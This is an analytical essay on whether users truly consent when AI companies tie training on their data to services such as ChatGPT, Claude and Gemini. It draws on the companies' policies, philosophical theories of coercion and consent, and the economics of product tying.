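# Bundled consent to AI training: when agreeing to a service's terms counts as real agreement

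## What people agree to when a service takes data for AI training

Bundled consent to AI training is an arrangement in which a company gets permission to train AI models on people's data by attaching the request to something they want for other reasons, such as a chatbot account, a place in search results, a business page on a social network, or an AI agent that can read email. One click on "Accept" covers both the service and the training. The click generally binds the user contractually. It is harder to establish that the user agreed in the ordinary sense, which means they understood the request and could have turned it down. That depends on what the company asked and what the user would have lost by refusing.

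### One ChatGPT account

Suppose a woman in Lyon opens a free account with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. She gives her name, contact details and date of birth, and accepts the terms. Over a few weeks she asks about a rash, uploads her lease, and pastes in an angry email from her brother. Her question, the lease and the email are all "Content" under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), which also covers images, audio, video and data from any service she connects.

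A setting named "Improve the model for everyone" controls whether OpenAI may train on this material. It is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. She can turn it off and keep her chat history, but she has to know it exists. While it is on, OpenAI may use her prompts, the replies, and her files and images to improve its models, and a limited number of staff and contractors may read them for that purpose. The company asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want someone to review, which is hard to avoid when asking about a rash.

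Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply in it. It may also train on sessions under its "Trusted Access" programmes for sensitive work, such as Daybreak. Codex, the company's coding tool, has a separate training setting for the contents of the user's coding environment.

Saved chats stay on the account until she deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it must keep them for security or legal reasons or has already de-identified them and separated them from her account. OpenAI's European policy links this last exception to users who allow training, so OpenAI can keep a conversation it has prepared for training after she deletes it.

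A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts in small steps. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence with its last word missing, "Instead of turning left, she turned". Early in training, the model's guesses are close to random. After each guess, the training procedure shifts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely, and it repeats this across millions of sentences. Fine-tuning is a later, narrower round of the same process, using data that the company has picked to shape particular behaviour.

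Training is hard to reverse because the finished model contains no file with the woman's name on it that an engineer could delete. Her conversations slightly changed numbers that millions of other texts also changed. The sure way to remove her influence is to train the model again without her data, and none of the policies here promises to do that for one user. OpenAI presents the lack of stored files as reassuring, since it means the model does not keep copies of what it processed. That reassurance is somewhat overstated, because OpenAI also removes duplicates from its data to reduce the risk of the model repeating it, a precaution that would be pointless if the model could never reproduce a passage.

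Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tells users in *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?* that switching training off keeps their chats, including stored ones, out of future training runs, but that their data remains in runs already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes a narrower promise, that new conversations will not be used after an opt-out. A default therefore does more than influence whether users opt out. If our user finds the setting in her sixth month, her chats from the first five may already have been used to train a model.

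People often confuse grounding with training. In grounding, the system fetches a source when the user asks a question and uses it in the reply. Google's chatbot Gemini grounds some of its replies on search results, and it can look up an email if the user has connected a mailbox. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and disconnecting the mailbox stops the fetching. But grounding can turn into training if the provider keeps the fetched material and later trains a model on it. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google uses photos that a user shares with Gemini from Google Photos to improve its services if the user's activity setting is on. By contrast, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, raw content from connected services such as Google Drive stays out of training unless someone copies it into the conversation.

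### Tying, bundling and presets

Economists and competition lawyers call it tying when a seller supplies one thing only to people who also accept a second. The thing people want is the tying product, and the thing they must accept to get it is the tied product. Here, the tying product is a service and the tied product is the use of the customer's data for AI, which is unusual because the customer supplies it. Under pure bundling, the two are available only together. Under mixed bundling, people can get them together or separately, usually at different prices. For example, a company might train on free users' chats but let subscribers refuse.

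By these definitions, the ChatGPT account above is not a tie, because its owner can refuse training without losing anything. It was closer to one in April 2023, when OpenAI introduced a single switch for chat history and training, according to an article carried by the site techyes. Anyone who refused training also gave up saved conversations. OpenAI has since separated the two settings, which is decent evidence that there was never a technical reason to combine them.

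Gemini still has the combined switch, under the name "Keep activity". With it on, Google saves chats, deletes them after 18 months unless the user picks another period, and uses them to train its models. With it off, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not train on them unless the user sends feedback. The user also loses the saved activity, the connection to Google Workspace (Gmail, Drive and the like), and Tasks, which lets Gemini carry out jobs in a remote browser. There may be a sound engineering reason to tie Tasks to storage, since an agent that works on a job over several days has to store something, but that would not explain tying Tasks to training. Deletion is incomplete here too. If human reviewers have read a chat, Google keeps a copy for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deletes the original.

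With an opt-in, a company trains on a person's data only if the person agrees, while with an opt-out it does so unless the person objects. Google uses both in its Gemini app. It trains on voice recordings and on video from Gemini Live, the app's spoken mode, only if the user switches that on, and it names consent as the legal basis. For typed chats, the setting was on by default for adults, as Google (2024) stated in an earlier version of the notice, and the legal basis is "legitimate interests". This ground in European data protection law permits processing without consent, subject to a balancing test and a right to object. OpenAI relies on the same ground for training. In Europe, then, these companies do not claim that users consented to training on ordinary chats. Users accept a contract, and the company justifies the training separately.

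The weakest form of agreement is the notice-only change, where a company rewrites its terms and treats continued use as acceptance. OpenAI's European policy allows this method for changes to the policy itself. The company will post the new version with its effective date on the same page, unless the law requires some other notice.

### The terms of six services

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), a study from Trinity College Dublin, examines how common these arrangements are in the terms that Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Mistral's Le Chat and ChatGPT apply to consumers in the European Union. It covers only documents that form part of the contract, 21 in all, in the versions archived on 6 November 2025. Four annotators worked in six different pairs, one pair to a service. Each member of a pair separately answered a fixed list of 59 questions with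 set answers, including whether the provider trains on inputs and outputs and what control the user has. Even with this list, the two annotators' records differed in 86 cases. In 57 of them one annotator recorded information that the other had not, and in 29 the two recorded different information. A colleague with experience of legal terms then settled each case with the pair.

Five of the six providers state in their terms that they train on what users type and on the model's replies, and they offer only an opt-out. Google discloses the training only in its privacy policy, which the study excluded because the contract terms do not incorporate it. All six services present the same terms to free and paying customers, a point Pandit and colleagues emphasise. They argue that providers can defend training as an exchange for a free service, but that this defence fails when people pay and still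 have to take extra steps to keep their data out. Although the providers train on these conversations themselves, all but DeepSeek forbid users to train models on the outputs.

The study lists Claude as the only service that still uses some data after an opt-out, because of its feedback buttons. By autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google also described feedback exceptions. A larger limit is that the study covers contracts and not the screens users see, so it shows what the defaults are but not whether a user would notice them.

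### How the terms changed in 2025

*Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (Naidu, 2026), a review by Open Terms Archive, which records successive versions of online services' terms, describes large companies collecting more data for AI over the year, on terms that vary by region. LinkedIn began training its models on profile data and public posts from users in the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Canada and Hong Kong, as it already did elsewhere. Users could opt out, but had to find and use the opt-out themselves. Google let Gemini Deep Research, a tool that compiles reports, draw on users' Gmail, Drive and Chat worldwide. Meta began using conversations with its AI tools to personalise content and advertising outside the EU, the UK and South Korea, with no opt-out.

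Only the LinkedIn change is directly about training. The Google change, as Naidu describes it, concerns access, and the Meta change concerns advertising. The regional pattern still suggests that companies build a way to refuse where the law requires one. Meta's new 2026 terms also let people in the EU and UK object to certain uses, as Cole (2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*.

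Anthropic did ask users when it changed its policy on training with consumer chats. It had previously trained on these chats only if users switched the setting on. Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) records the move to training unless users opt out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, published on 28 August 2025, presented the change as giving users a choice. New users would choose at sign-up. Existing users, both free and paying, would see a pop-up and have to make a selection to keep using Claude after 8 October, a deadline first set for 28 September. Anthropic would keep users' data for five years if they allowed training and for 30 days if they refused. Business customers were not affected.

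According to techyes, the pop-up had a large heading about updates to the terms and a big black "Accept" button. Below, in smaller print, was a line about allowing Anthropic to train on chats and coding sessions, with a toggle already set to "On". ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* noted that a "Not now" option let users postpone the decision. Users still had to decide by the deadline, which is better than a notice-only change, and they could refuse without penalty. But one button both accepted the contract and confirmed the toggle, so a user who clicked it in a hurry agreed to five years of retention. The current help pages refer to users who "choose to allow" training, which overstates how deliberate the choice was for people who clicked the button without reading the small print.

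Across the industry, opting out is now the normal way to refuse AI training on one's data. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI all collect conversations to improve their responses, and James (2026), in *How to stop AI companies from training on your data*, explains how to turn this off.

### Three different faults

Public anger over AI clauses has mostly been about surprise. In 2023, users of the video-call service Zoom objected to new terms that seemed to let it train AI on their content, and Zoom then said it would not do so without consent. In 2024, after an update about automated access to customers' stored files, Adobe, which makes Photoshop, had to explain that it would not train AI on them. Andrews recounts both disputes in *Why terms of service should be on your AI governance radar*, along with a February 2024 warning from the US Federal Trade Commission that companies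 risk breaking the law if they rewrite their privacy commitments to feed AI products. WeTransfer, a file-sending service, withdrew a clause about machine learning in July 2025 after a similar outcry.

Those disputes tend to run together three complaints that have different remedies.

Services sometimes don't tell people whether they train AI on their data, a problem that clear notice solves. When Fortune (2024) asked TikTok whether it built generative AI models with user data, the company did not respond.

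Sometimes people know, or could know, that a service trains on their data, but the service doesn't ask them about it separately. Anthropic's pop-up disclosed the training and let users refuse it, but one button both accepted the terms and submitted their choice about training. A service can fix this by asking about training separately, with no answer preselected.

Sometimes people cannot refuse, or can refuse only by giving up something they wanted from the service. Fortune reported in 2024 that users in countries without a data privacy law could keep their posts out of Meta's AI training only by making their accounts private, which is a poor option for someone who posts to reach the public. Neither clear notice nor a separate question helps here, because a person can read every word and answer carefully but still have to agree or go without what they came for.

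The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026) that people should always be able to opt out of training. Gemini's "Keep activity" switch literally meets that standard, but turning it off also disconnects the user's email. The difficult part of the problem is whether users have a real option to refuse when refusing means losing that connection.

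## When agreement given under a condition is still free

In many ordinary agreements, as with Gemini's "Keep activity" switch, people lose something by refusing. A baker gives bread only to people who pay, and nobody thinks the prospect of going without bread invalidates the customer's consent to the price. A condition alone therefore can't make an agreement unfree. Philosophers have mostly judged whether a condition undermines consent by what the person would lose by refusing and whether the other side had any right to take it away.

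### What consent does and what can spoil it

Consent makes an act permissible when it would otherwise wrong the person consenting. Ferguson (2024), in *Exploitation's grounding problem*, points out that consent turns theft into borrowing and assault into a boxing match. Reading a stranger's letters to build a product would ordinarily wrong her unless she consented. A company that relies on legitimate interests instead of consent in effect claims that it needs no such permission. People who accept that claim have less reason to care whether the user agreed freely. The claim is easier to accept for a recipe request than for a question about a rash.

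Saying yes doesn't always amount to valid consent. Deceit invalidates consent if the person would have refused had she known the truth. On Ferguson's account, pressure invalidates it when high stakes or a rushed deadline lead her into a mistake. A university that gives a job candidate weeks to answer is applying ordinary pressure, but one that demands an answer on the spot may be applying too much. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up gave people about six weeks to decide, so it didn't rush them. Even with that much time, people can make the same mistake by clicking a large black button out of habit.

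Coercion is the hardest of these to define, and it matters most for bundled requests, because a well-informed user with plenty of time may still have agreed only to avoid losing access to the service.

### Threats, offers and the baseline

In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick tried to state exactly when one person coerces another. In the simplified version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on coercion, P coerces Q when P wants to keep Q from doing A and tells Q that if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing A less attractive to Q than not doing it. Q must also find this credible and not do A, partly to make that consequence less likely.

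Suppose A is refusing to let a company train on one's chats, and the consequence is losing the account. Every successful bundled request then meets these conditions. So does every successful sale, if A is keeping one's money. Nozick therefore needed a way to tell threats, which coerce, from offers, which he thought normally don't. He compared the proposal with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events".

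A proposal is a threat if the outcome the person likes less is worse than the baseline, and an offer if it isn't. A robber is making a threat because a passer-by who refuses gets hurt, and people who keep their wallets don't normally get hurt. A travel agent is making an offer because a customer who refuses gets no holiday, and people don't normally get free holidays.

"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and Nozick saw that the two can differ. Suppose a slave owner beats a slave every day, and one morning proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens but a threat compared with what ought to happen, and surely "threat" is the right answer. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

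Nozick applied the same rule to a drug supplier who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 and one day demands that the addict also do a disagreeable task. Morally, the supplier perhaps ought to sell nothing, but the addict prefers the usual arrangement, so Nozick concluded that the new demand is a threat. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* contrasts this result with the slave case. An online service that adds an AI clause to existing accounts looks a lot like this supplier.

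Some readers find the supplier case unconvincing. A set of ethics lecture notes on Nozick, *Coercion* (2026), compares it to a shop that sells bread at one price for a year and then raises the price steeply. The new price may be unfair, but the shopkeeper has only made a worse offer. Harry Frankfurt, another philosopher who replied to Nozick, agreed about price rises. He thought withholding something becomes a threat only when the seller has the buyer in his power and abuses that position. According to the companion notes on Frankfurt, also titled *Coercion* (2026), this requires that the buyer can't readily get the thing elsewhere, that she needs it to avoid a serious decline in her welfare, and that the seller demands an improper price.

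Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) uses a moral baseline, defining a threat as a proposal to leave the other person worse off than she *ought* to be, which usually means violating her rights. On this account, the threat coerces only if she also has no reasonable choice except to give in. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* gives an example that favours this kind of view. An employer who says "do your job or I will fire you" does not coerce the employee, but one who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" does.

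A drawback of Wertheimer's approach is that we need to know what a company owes its users before we can say whether it coerced them. If we call a tie coercive because it is wrong, we can't then argue that it is wrong because it is coercive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, however, Wertheimer thought that several baselines were useful and that the choice among them depends on what the claim is about.

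Kiener also says that a blackmailer may be free to do what he threatens, such as reporting a crime, and that the wrong lies in tying it to an unrelated demand, such as enrolling in a clinical trial. Likewise, a company may close a free account and may ask for training data, and the complaint is that it tied the two together. But an unrelated condition isn't enough to make an offer blackmail, since a café that gives free coffee to people who join its mailing list wrongs no one. The blackmailer's demand is objectionable because refusing it would leave the victim so much worse off, so a critic of tying still has to show that refusing leaves the user much worse off.

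Sometimes the company itself has made it hard to refuse. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman argued that offers can also be coercive. In his best-known example, an employer offers a destitute islander a job at miserable pay while preventing anyone from building boats. He thought the offer should be compared with what she could get if the employer stopped interfering. A mail provider that makes it difficult to move messages and contacts elsewhere, and then adds a training clause, would be in a similar position.

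### Whether the alternatives are good enough

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz argued that an autonomous life requires an adequate range of options as well as freedom from coercion and manipulation. He imagined a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on, who can decide when to eat and sleep but nothing more important. He also imagined a woman on an island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so that every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither is autonomous, though no person is threatening them.

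Raz's condition concerns a person's whole range of options and does not require any single one. Someone who has to give up a particular chatbot still has an adequate range. The condition starts to matter when she needs a service to get something like a job or medical care.

Other writers apply a similar idea to single choices. Serena Olsaretti has argued that consent requires sufficiently good alternatives, and Joel Feinberg thought that a very bad alternative could make even an offer coercive. His example is a millionaire who will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the mother sleeps with him. Feinberg thought this offer was coercive even though the millionaire didn't cause the illness.

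Ferguson thinks bad alternatives invalidate consent only if the other party was obliged to treat the person better, because only then is threatening to walk away wrong. If bad alternatives always invalidated consent, people with bad options could not validly accept a job that improved their lives. Ferguson seems right about who is to blame, but the mother's choice is plainly not free, whatever the millionaire owed her.

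### The non-worseness argument

Many of these cases also involve exploitation, which most philosophers understand as taking unfair advantage of someone. A deal can be exploitative even if both sides gain from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on exploitation gives the example of a trader who sells water to disaster victims at $12 a bottle. The buyers are better off with the water than without it, but the trader still seems to wrong them by charging that much.

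Kuyumcuoğlu explains in *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge* that Wertheimer judged whether such a price was unfair by comparing it with the price the parties would have reached in a hypothetical competitive market. Critics find this test conservative because it takes markets as the measure of fairness. It is also hard to apply to training data, because nobody quotes a price for one person's chats.

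The strongest defence of bundling is that even if the terms are unfair, this matters little. Nobody is obliged to offer the public a free chatbot. A user who accepts the training clause prefers the chatbot with the clause to no chatbot, so the company has made her better off, with her agreement. On this view, since the company would have done nothing wrong by offering no chatbot, it does not wrong her by offering one on a condition.

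The non-worseness claim, in its careful form, holds that an interaction can't be worse than no interaction if it benefits both sides, both consent to it, it harms no third party, and the stronger side had a right to avoid it altogether. Wertheimer stated the claim without accepting it. Matt Zwolinski has used it to defend sweatshops and high prices after disasters, where it seems odd to blame the people who give some help more than the many who give none.

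Several replies are available, and they vary in how much they achieve.

One reply is that training on private messages often doesn't meet the claim's own conditions. When the woman in Lyon pasted her brother's email into ChatGPT, he got no access to the chatbot in return and agreed to nothing. The reply works well for email, since a mailbox consists largely of what other people wrote, but it is weak for a chat about tax rules. It shows that the brother may have been wronged, but not whether the company wronged his sister.

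The company may also have no right to refuse service. If it has promised to keep an account open, or has a duty to provide the service, then refusing is already wrong and can't be the acceptable alternative against which its condition is judged. This argument works very well where the company has such a duty, but most providers of consumer software don't.

*Wage Exploitation and the Nonworseness Claim* (Faraci 2019) gives the most general reply. Faraci imagines an owner who could hire a worker on fair terms, hire him on unfair terms, or not hire him. The non-worseness claim compares only the last two. Faraci argues that fairness can govern how people divide what they create together even though neither had to work with the other. Zwolinski objects that it is strange for someone to acquire new duties by helping. Faraci agrees that it would be bizarre to let people give nothing to charity but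 require them to give a tenth of their income if they give anything. He answers that the owner is also taking a share of a joint product, and may be taking too much.

This shows that a conditional service can wrong the person who accepts it, but not that tying a particular service to AI training is unfair. That depends on whether the company had a fair alternative, such as offering the same service without the training. If the training data pays for the free service, the fair alternative may be a subscription, or there may be none.

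A defender of bundling can answer that the user waived any claim to fairer terms when she agreed. But in Faraci's example, if I owe you $100 and you accept $50 because you can't make me pay the rest, you haven't forgiven the other $50. Ferguson's competing example is his own old smartwatch, worth about $75. He could sell it to a neighbour for $20 or give it away, so he must also be able to accept an unfair price for it, provided his consent is valid. Both examples seem right, but they differ in that the creditor was owed something before the bargaining began. A new user of a chatbot is more like the seller of the watch, while someone whose provider changes the terms after ten years may be more like the creditor.

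None of this settles whether a government should ban bundling. Faraci thinks that even when an employer acts wrongly, outsiders should leave the arrangement alone if interfering would only cost the worker the job. By the same reasoning, a government should leave bundling alone if companies would respond to a ban by closing the service. But a monopolist forbidden to charge an exorbitant price may charge a reasonable one instead. OpenAI kept offering chat history after it separated that setting from training, so it's far from obvious that users must choose between a bundle and no service.

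### What exactly the person authorised

Even freely given consent permits only some actions. In *The Scope of Consent* (2021), Tom Dougherty argues that which actions a person permits depends on the evidence that bears on how to interpret her consent. Her private intentions don't determine this, because the other party may have no way of knowing them.

When someone accepts a chatbot's terms so that she can ask about her lease, her click is strong evidence that she agrees to let the company process the question. If the only mention of training is a phrase about improving services in a linked document, her click is weak evidence that she agrees to let the company train on the lease. Leaving a clearly labelled training switch on after reading the label would be much better evidence.

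*I Clicked “I Agree”, But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, concludes that consent to generative AI can hardly be specific because the possible uses are virtually limitless. In one of its cases, a voice actor agrees to record an audiobook, and an AI trained on the recording could later deliver political endorsements. The conclusion goes too far, because a person can permit one kind of use, such as training a general chat model, and exclude another, such as imitating her voice, without foreseeing every result. Someone who lets a newspaper print her letter can't foresee what every reader will do with it either.

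The article's argument about time is more convincing. Because training is so hard to reverse, agreeing to it is a bigger decision, and the company needs better evidence that the person meant to agree.

Time also matters when the data is older than the request. Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues (2025), in *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI*, describe companies quietly changing their terms to train on data they already hold. On Dougherty's account, the original permission doesn't cover this if nothing at the time suggested it, and continuing to use the service is poor evidence of a new permission. One member of a conversation also can't authorise the use of what the others wrote, and Knodel and colleagues list group consent among the things to consider before adding AI features to encrypted messaging.

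### Whether mass terms are agreement at all

The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin would say that most of this analysis skips an earlier question, which is whether people agreed at all. In *Boilerplate* (2013), she argues that people don't read standard terms, couldn't understand many of them, and couldn't change them. She also argues that companies use these terms to strip whole populations of legal rights, such as the right to go to court. She thinks calling this "agreement" debases the idea of agreement that gives contracts their moral authority.

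Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, take a similar position on people whose data ends up in AI systems. They define consent as a chance to agree or refuse without coercion, and hold that broad terms of service can't feasibly provide it. They take this from earlier work and don't test it in their own twelve interviews.

The classic reply predates Radin. In 1960, Karl Llewellyn, an American contract lawyer, suggested that a person who signs a form agrees specifically to the few terms she bargained over, such as the price, and gives blanket assent to the rest, provided they aren't unreasonable or indecent. Sensible people do this because nobody has time to negotiate the small print of a train ticket. Omri Ben-Shahar, reviewing Radin's book, added that harsh terms can help poorer customers by keeping prices down.

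Llewellyn's reply works well for terms about how a company delivers what the customer came for, but less well for a clause that takes something more from her for the company's own purposes. If blanket assent covered every such clause, it would give the company a permission she never considered giving. Radin's objection is much weaker when the request is one plain sentence on its own screen, because people can and do read one sentence.

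### Three cases

Imagine three services.

- A new free chatbot says on its sign-up screen, in one sentence, that it trains on all chats. Anyone who dislikes this can use one of several comparable chatbots that allow refusal.
- An email provider tells a woman who opened her free account ten years ago that it will start training on mailboxes next month. If she refuses, it will close the account, after giving her time to download her messages.
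- An app is the only way to book a doctor in a small town. It has always trained on what patients type into it, including their symptoms.

| | New chatbot | Old email account | Only booking app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Offer | Threat | Threat, if patients ought to have access to a doctor |
| Wertheimer on coercion | Offer | Threat only if she has a right to the old terms | Threat only if the company owes her access |
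| Frankfurt | Offer | Worse offer, unless she badly needs this account | Threat, if training is an improper price |
| Raz | Adequate options | Adequate options | Inadequate options |
| Wertheimer's market test for exploitation | Probably fair | Probably unfair | Probably unfair |

Agreeing to AI training as a condition of using a chatbot is an easy case of free agreement. Radin's worry that people don't really agree to terms they haven't read hardly applies, because the notice is one sentence long. This conclusion would be less secure if every rival imposed the same condition, though a person can also live without a chatbot.

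Theorists disagree most about the email account. Nozick's supplier is an almost exact precedent. The obvious reply is to compare the provider to the bread shop, but a customer who leaves the shop loses only the chance to buy more bread there. The account holder loses an address that her bank, her doctor and a hundred websites use to reach her, and she gave it to them under the old terms. The deal looks exploitative because the provider can now get her to accept a clause that she might have refused when she signed up.

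Whether it is also coercive on Wertheimer's view depends on what she is entitled to. The original terms very likely allowed the provider to change them, but if Radin is right, a clause that nobody read can't do much to cancel her claim.

For future messages, the provider is proposing new terms for a free service, with notice, and she can leave. Her stored messages are different, because she entrusted them to the provider for another purpose. Making her choose between losing the account and permitting training on ten years of letters uses what she already had as leverage. Her consent may still be partly valid. Ferguson considers a person who hands over a bite of her sandwich because someone threatens to flick her ear. That person's consent is arguably only partly valid, and he would ask whether it passes some threshold. He doesn't say where the threshold lies, and the email case may well fall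 near it.

The theorists disagree about who is responsible in the booking app case. A patient who needs a doctor isn't choosing freely, for the reason Raz gives. Wertheimer would ask who owes her access, and the answer may be the health service that made the app compulsory. Joan McGregor, who looks at bargaining power instead of baselines, would more readily blame the company, because she thinks a stronger party coerces if it takes advantage of someone who depends on it and whose health or safety it can affect.

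### Conditions that most of the theories share

Despite these disagreements, an agreement to training that meets the following conditions would satisfy most of these writers.

- When she agrees, the person can tell that the company is asking to train on her data, and roughly which data. A switch called "Keep activity" doesn't make this clear by itself.
- Refusing doesn't take away anything that she already had or was entitled to. European data protection law has a similar idea in its rule that consent must be freely given.
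- If refusing means going without the service, she has a tolerable substitute for whatever she needs it for.
- The company stays within what the evidence shows that she permitted. That excludes other people's messages, and data from before the request unless the company asked about it specifically.

A strict follower of Wertheimer would drop the requirement that the person have a substitute when the company owes her nothing, and Frankfurt would allow a company to worsen the terms of something she can easily replace. The list doesn't include a fair split of the gains, because philosophers more often treat unfairness as a flaw in the bargain than in the consent.

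## Why companies tie data to services, and what a yes reveals

A company that wants people's chats for training could charge for its service and buy data separately from anyone willing to sell it. Tying the two looks like a way to get more from people who need the service. But for decades, many economists thought that a monopolist usually gains nothing by tying. Their argument works well for things sold for money but fails when the service is free, as the basic versions of most chatbots are.

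### Only one monopoly profit

The argument grew out of teaching at the University of Chicago, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork later made it famous among lawyers. Suppose a company has the only decent mail service, worth €10 a month to each customer. It also makes a chatbot worth €5 a month to them, while a rival makes a better one worth €7. Running costs are zero. If the company sells the two separately, it charges €10 for mail. Competition pushes the price of its chatbot to zero, and the rival can charge €2 because its chatbot is worth that much more. The company earns €10 a month per customer.

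Now the company refuses to sell mail without its chatbot. The rival cuts its price to zero, so a customer who skips the bundle gets €7 of value for free. The bundle is worth €15 to her, so the company can charge at most €8. It takes over the chatbot market but earns €2 less per customer than before. If the two chatbots had been equally good, it would have earned €10 either way, because mail was worth €10 to customers and the company was already charging that much. *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (Whinston, 1989) sums up the Chicago view: "there is only one monopoly profit that can be extracted."

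Posner's example was a computer company that makes its customers buy its punch cards. A customer will pay $1 for a computation that takes one second of machine time and ten cards, which cost a cent each on the open market. She pays $1 in total whether the company rents her the machine for 90 cents and lets her buy cards anywhere, or gives the machine time away and charges 10 cents a card.

The same reasoning applies to data. Suppose a customer would pay €10 for a service that costs €3 to provide. She would need €7 to make up for the harm of training on her chats, and the chats are worth €4 to the company. Without training, the company can charge her €10 and earn €7. If it insists on training, she will pay at most €3, and the company earns €4, which is her €3 plus €4 of data minus €3 of costs. A monopolist that can charge this customer what the service is worth to her therefore has no reason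 to take data that hurts her more than it helps the company.

### What changes at a price of zero

Suppose the same service has to be free. The company loses €3 on her without her data and earns €1 with it. Since the service is free, the company no longer has to cut its price when it insists on training. So it trains on her chats even though this costs her €7 and brings the company only €4.

*A Leverage Theory of Tying in Two-Sided Markets with Non-Negative Price Constraints* (Choi and Jeon, 2019) gives a more general version, in which a monopolist ties a second service to its first. In the mail company example, suppose each chatbot user now also brings in €6 of side revenue. In the paper's main model this revenue comes from advertisers, but Choi and Jeon note that it could also come from selling users' data. Both chatbot makers would then be willing to pay people to use their product.

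Companies can't simply pay users for their data, because people would take the money without really using the service. Choi and Jeon imagine Google paying people to search. Some would search at random all day, or write a program to do it, and the advertisers would get nothing. Banks can pay cashback on credit cards because they earn a fee on each purchase. Chats are more like searches, since anyone paid by the message has a reason to type rubbish, which is poor training data.

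| | Company's profit per customer, sold separately | Company's profit per customer, tied |
|---|---|---|
| No side revenue | €10 | €8 |
| €6 side revenue, prices can go below zero | €10 | €8 |
| €6 side revenue, prices can't go below zero | €10 | €14 |

When prices can go below zero, the rival responds to the tie by paying people up to €6 to use its chatbot, and the Chicago result holds. When they can't, the rival can only offer its chatbot for free. The company then sells the bundle for €8 and collects another €6 in side revenue, and the rival loses its users even though its chatbot is better.

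Customers gain in this version because the rival's price falls from €2 to nothing and the company has to offer them as good a deal. Total welfare falls because everyone ends up with the worse chatbot. Choi and Jeon warn that the gain depends on assuming that all customers are alike. If the rival would have been free anyway, the tie doesn't lower any price. In their analysis of the European case about Google's shopping service, where search and price comparison are both free, tying leaves users worse off.

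A tie also works less well when people use several services at once. With the numbers above, it pays only if more than a third of customers stay with the bundled chatbot alone.

People can easily use two chatbots, which limits what a company can gain by forcing its own on its mail customers. That option does less to limit a company that puts a training clause in the terms of a chatbot someone already prefers.

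### Sorting customers and starving rivals

Companies also bundle because customers value things differently. Suppose one customer would pay €8 for mail and €2 for photo storage, while another would pay €2 for mail and €8 for storage. If the company sells them separately, its best price for each is €8, and it makes one sale of each for a total of €16. If it sells a bundle at €10, both customers buy it, for a total of €20. *Multiproduct Monopoly, Commodity Bundling, and Correlation of Values*, by McAfee, McMillan and Whinston, traces the idea to George Stigler and credits Adams and Yellen's *Commodity Bundling and the Burden of Monopoly* (1976) with developing it. Schmalensee's *Commodity Bundling* (1981) found that pure bundling works by making buyers more alike in what they would pay, so that one price captures more of it. In the cases he examined, pure bundling apparently always left buyers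 worse off than separate sales did.

Whinston's own argument explains how tying can drive rivals out. The Chicago argument assumes that rivals in the tied market can survive at any size, but rivals with large fixed costs need a minimum number of customers. A monopolist that has committed itself to selling only the bundle, for instance by building the two products as one, can earn its monopoly profit only by selling a lot of bundles, so it prices them aggressively. The rival loses sales and may close, after which prices often rise. In Whinston's simplest case, where all customers value the monopoly product equally, the strategy fails without that commitment, and a clause in the terms of service is a weak commitment because it is easy to change. Choi and Jeon's tie needs no commitment, so it is a better guide to free services.

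### Privacy-policy tying

Condorelli and Padilla (2024), in *Data-Driven Envelopment with Privacy-Policy Tying*, study privacy-policy tying, which they define as providing a service only to people who accept a privacy policy that lets the company combine their data from all its services. Padilla explained in Compass Lexecon's *Platform Envelopment Through Privacy Policy Tying* (2020) that the German competition authority's case against Facebook prompted the work. He accepted that Facebook's privacy policies could be coercive, but wanted to know whether and how they also damaged competition.

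The model has two markets that share customers, each with its own monopolist. The service in the secondary market produces data that makes the service in the primary market more profitable. The secondary monopolist can enter the primary market only if it has the data and the primary monopolist doesn't. The primary monopolist can also move first.

Langus and Lipatov (2021) criticise the model in *Does Envelopment through Data Advantage Call for New Regulation?* and illustrate it with Google as the monopolist in search advertising and Fitbit as the monopolist in fitness trackers.

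1. Fitbit's trackers collect location data that would help it sell targeted advertising, so Fitbit considers entering Google's market.
2. Google starts selling trackers first, possibly below cost, and requires buyers to let it combine the tracker data with everything else it holds.
3. Google wins the tracker customers and their data. As Condorelli and Padilla (2020), in *Harnessing Platform Envelopment in the Digital World*, point out, the consent can pay for the cheap product, because the company earns money from the data in its original market.
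4. Without the data, Fitbit can't profitably enter advertising, and Google keeps its monopoly there.

Advertisers lose because they never get a second seller. Tracker buyers gain because companies compete for their business. Each buyer may be right to accept the policy, but together their acceptances protect a monopoly in a market that many of them never deal with. Their agreement shows that the tracker was a good deal for them, not how the arrangement affects advertisers.

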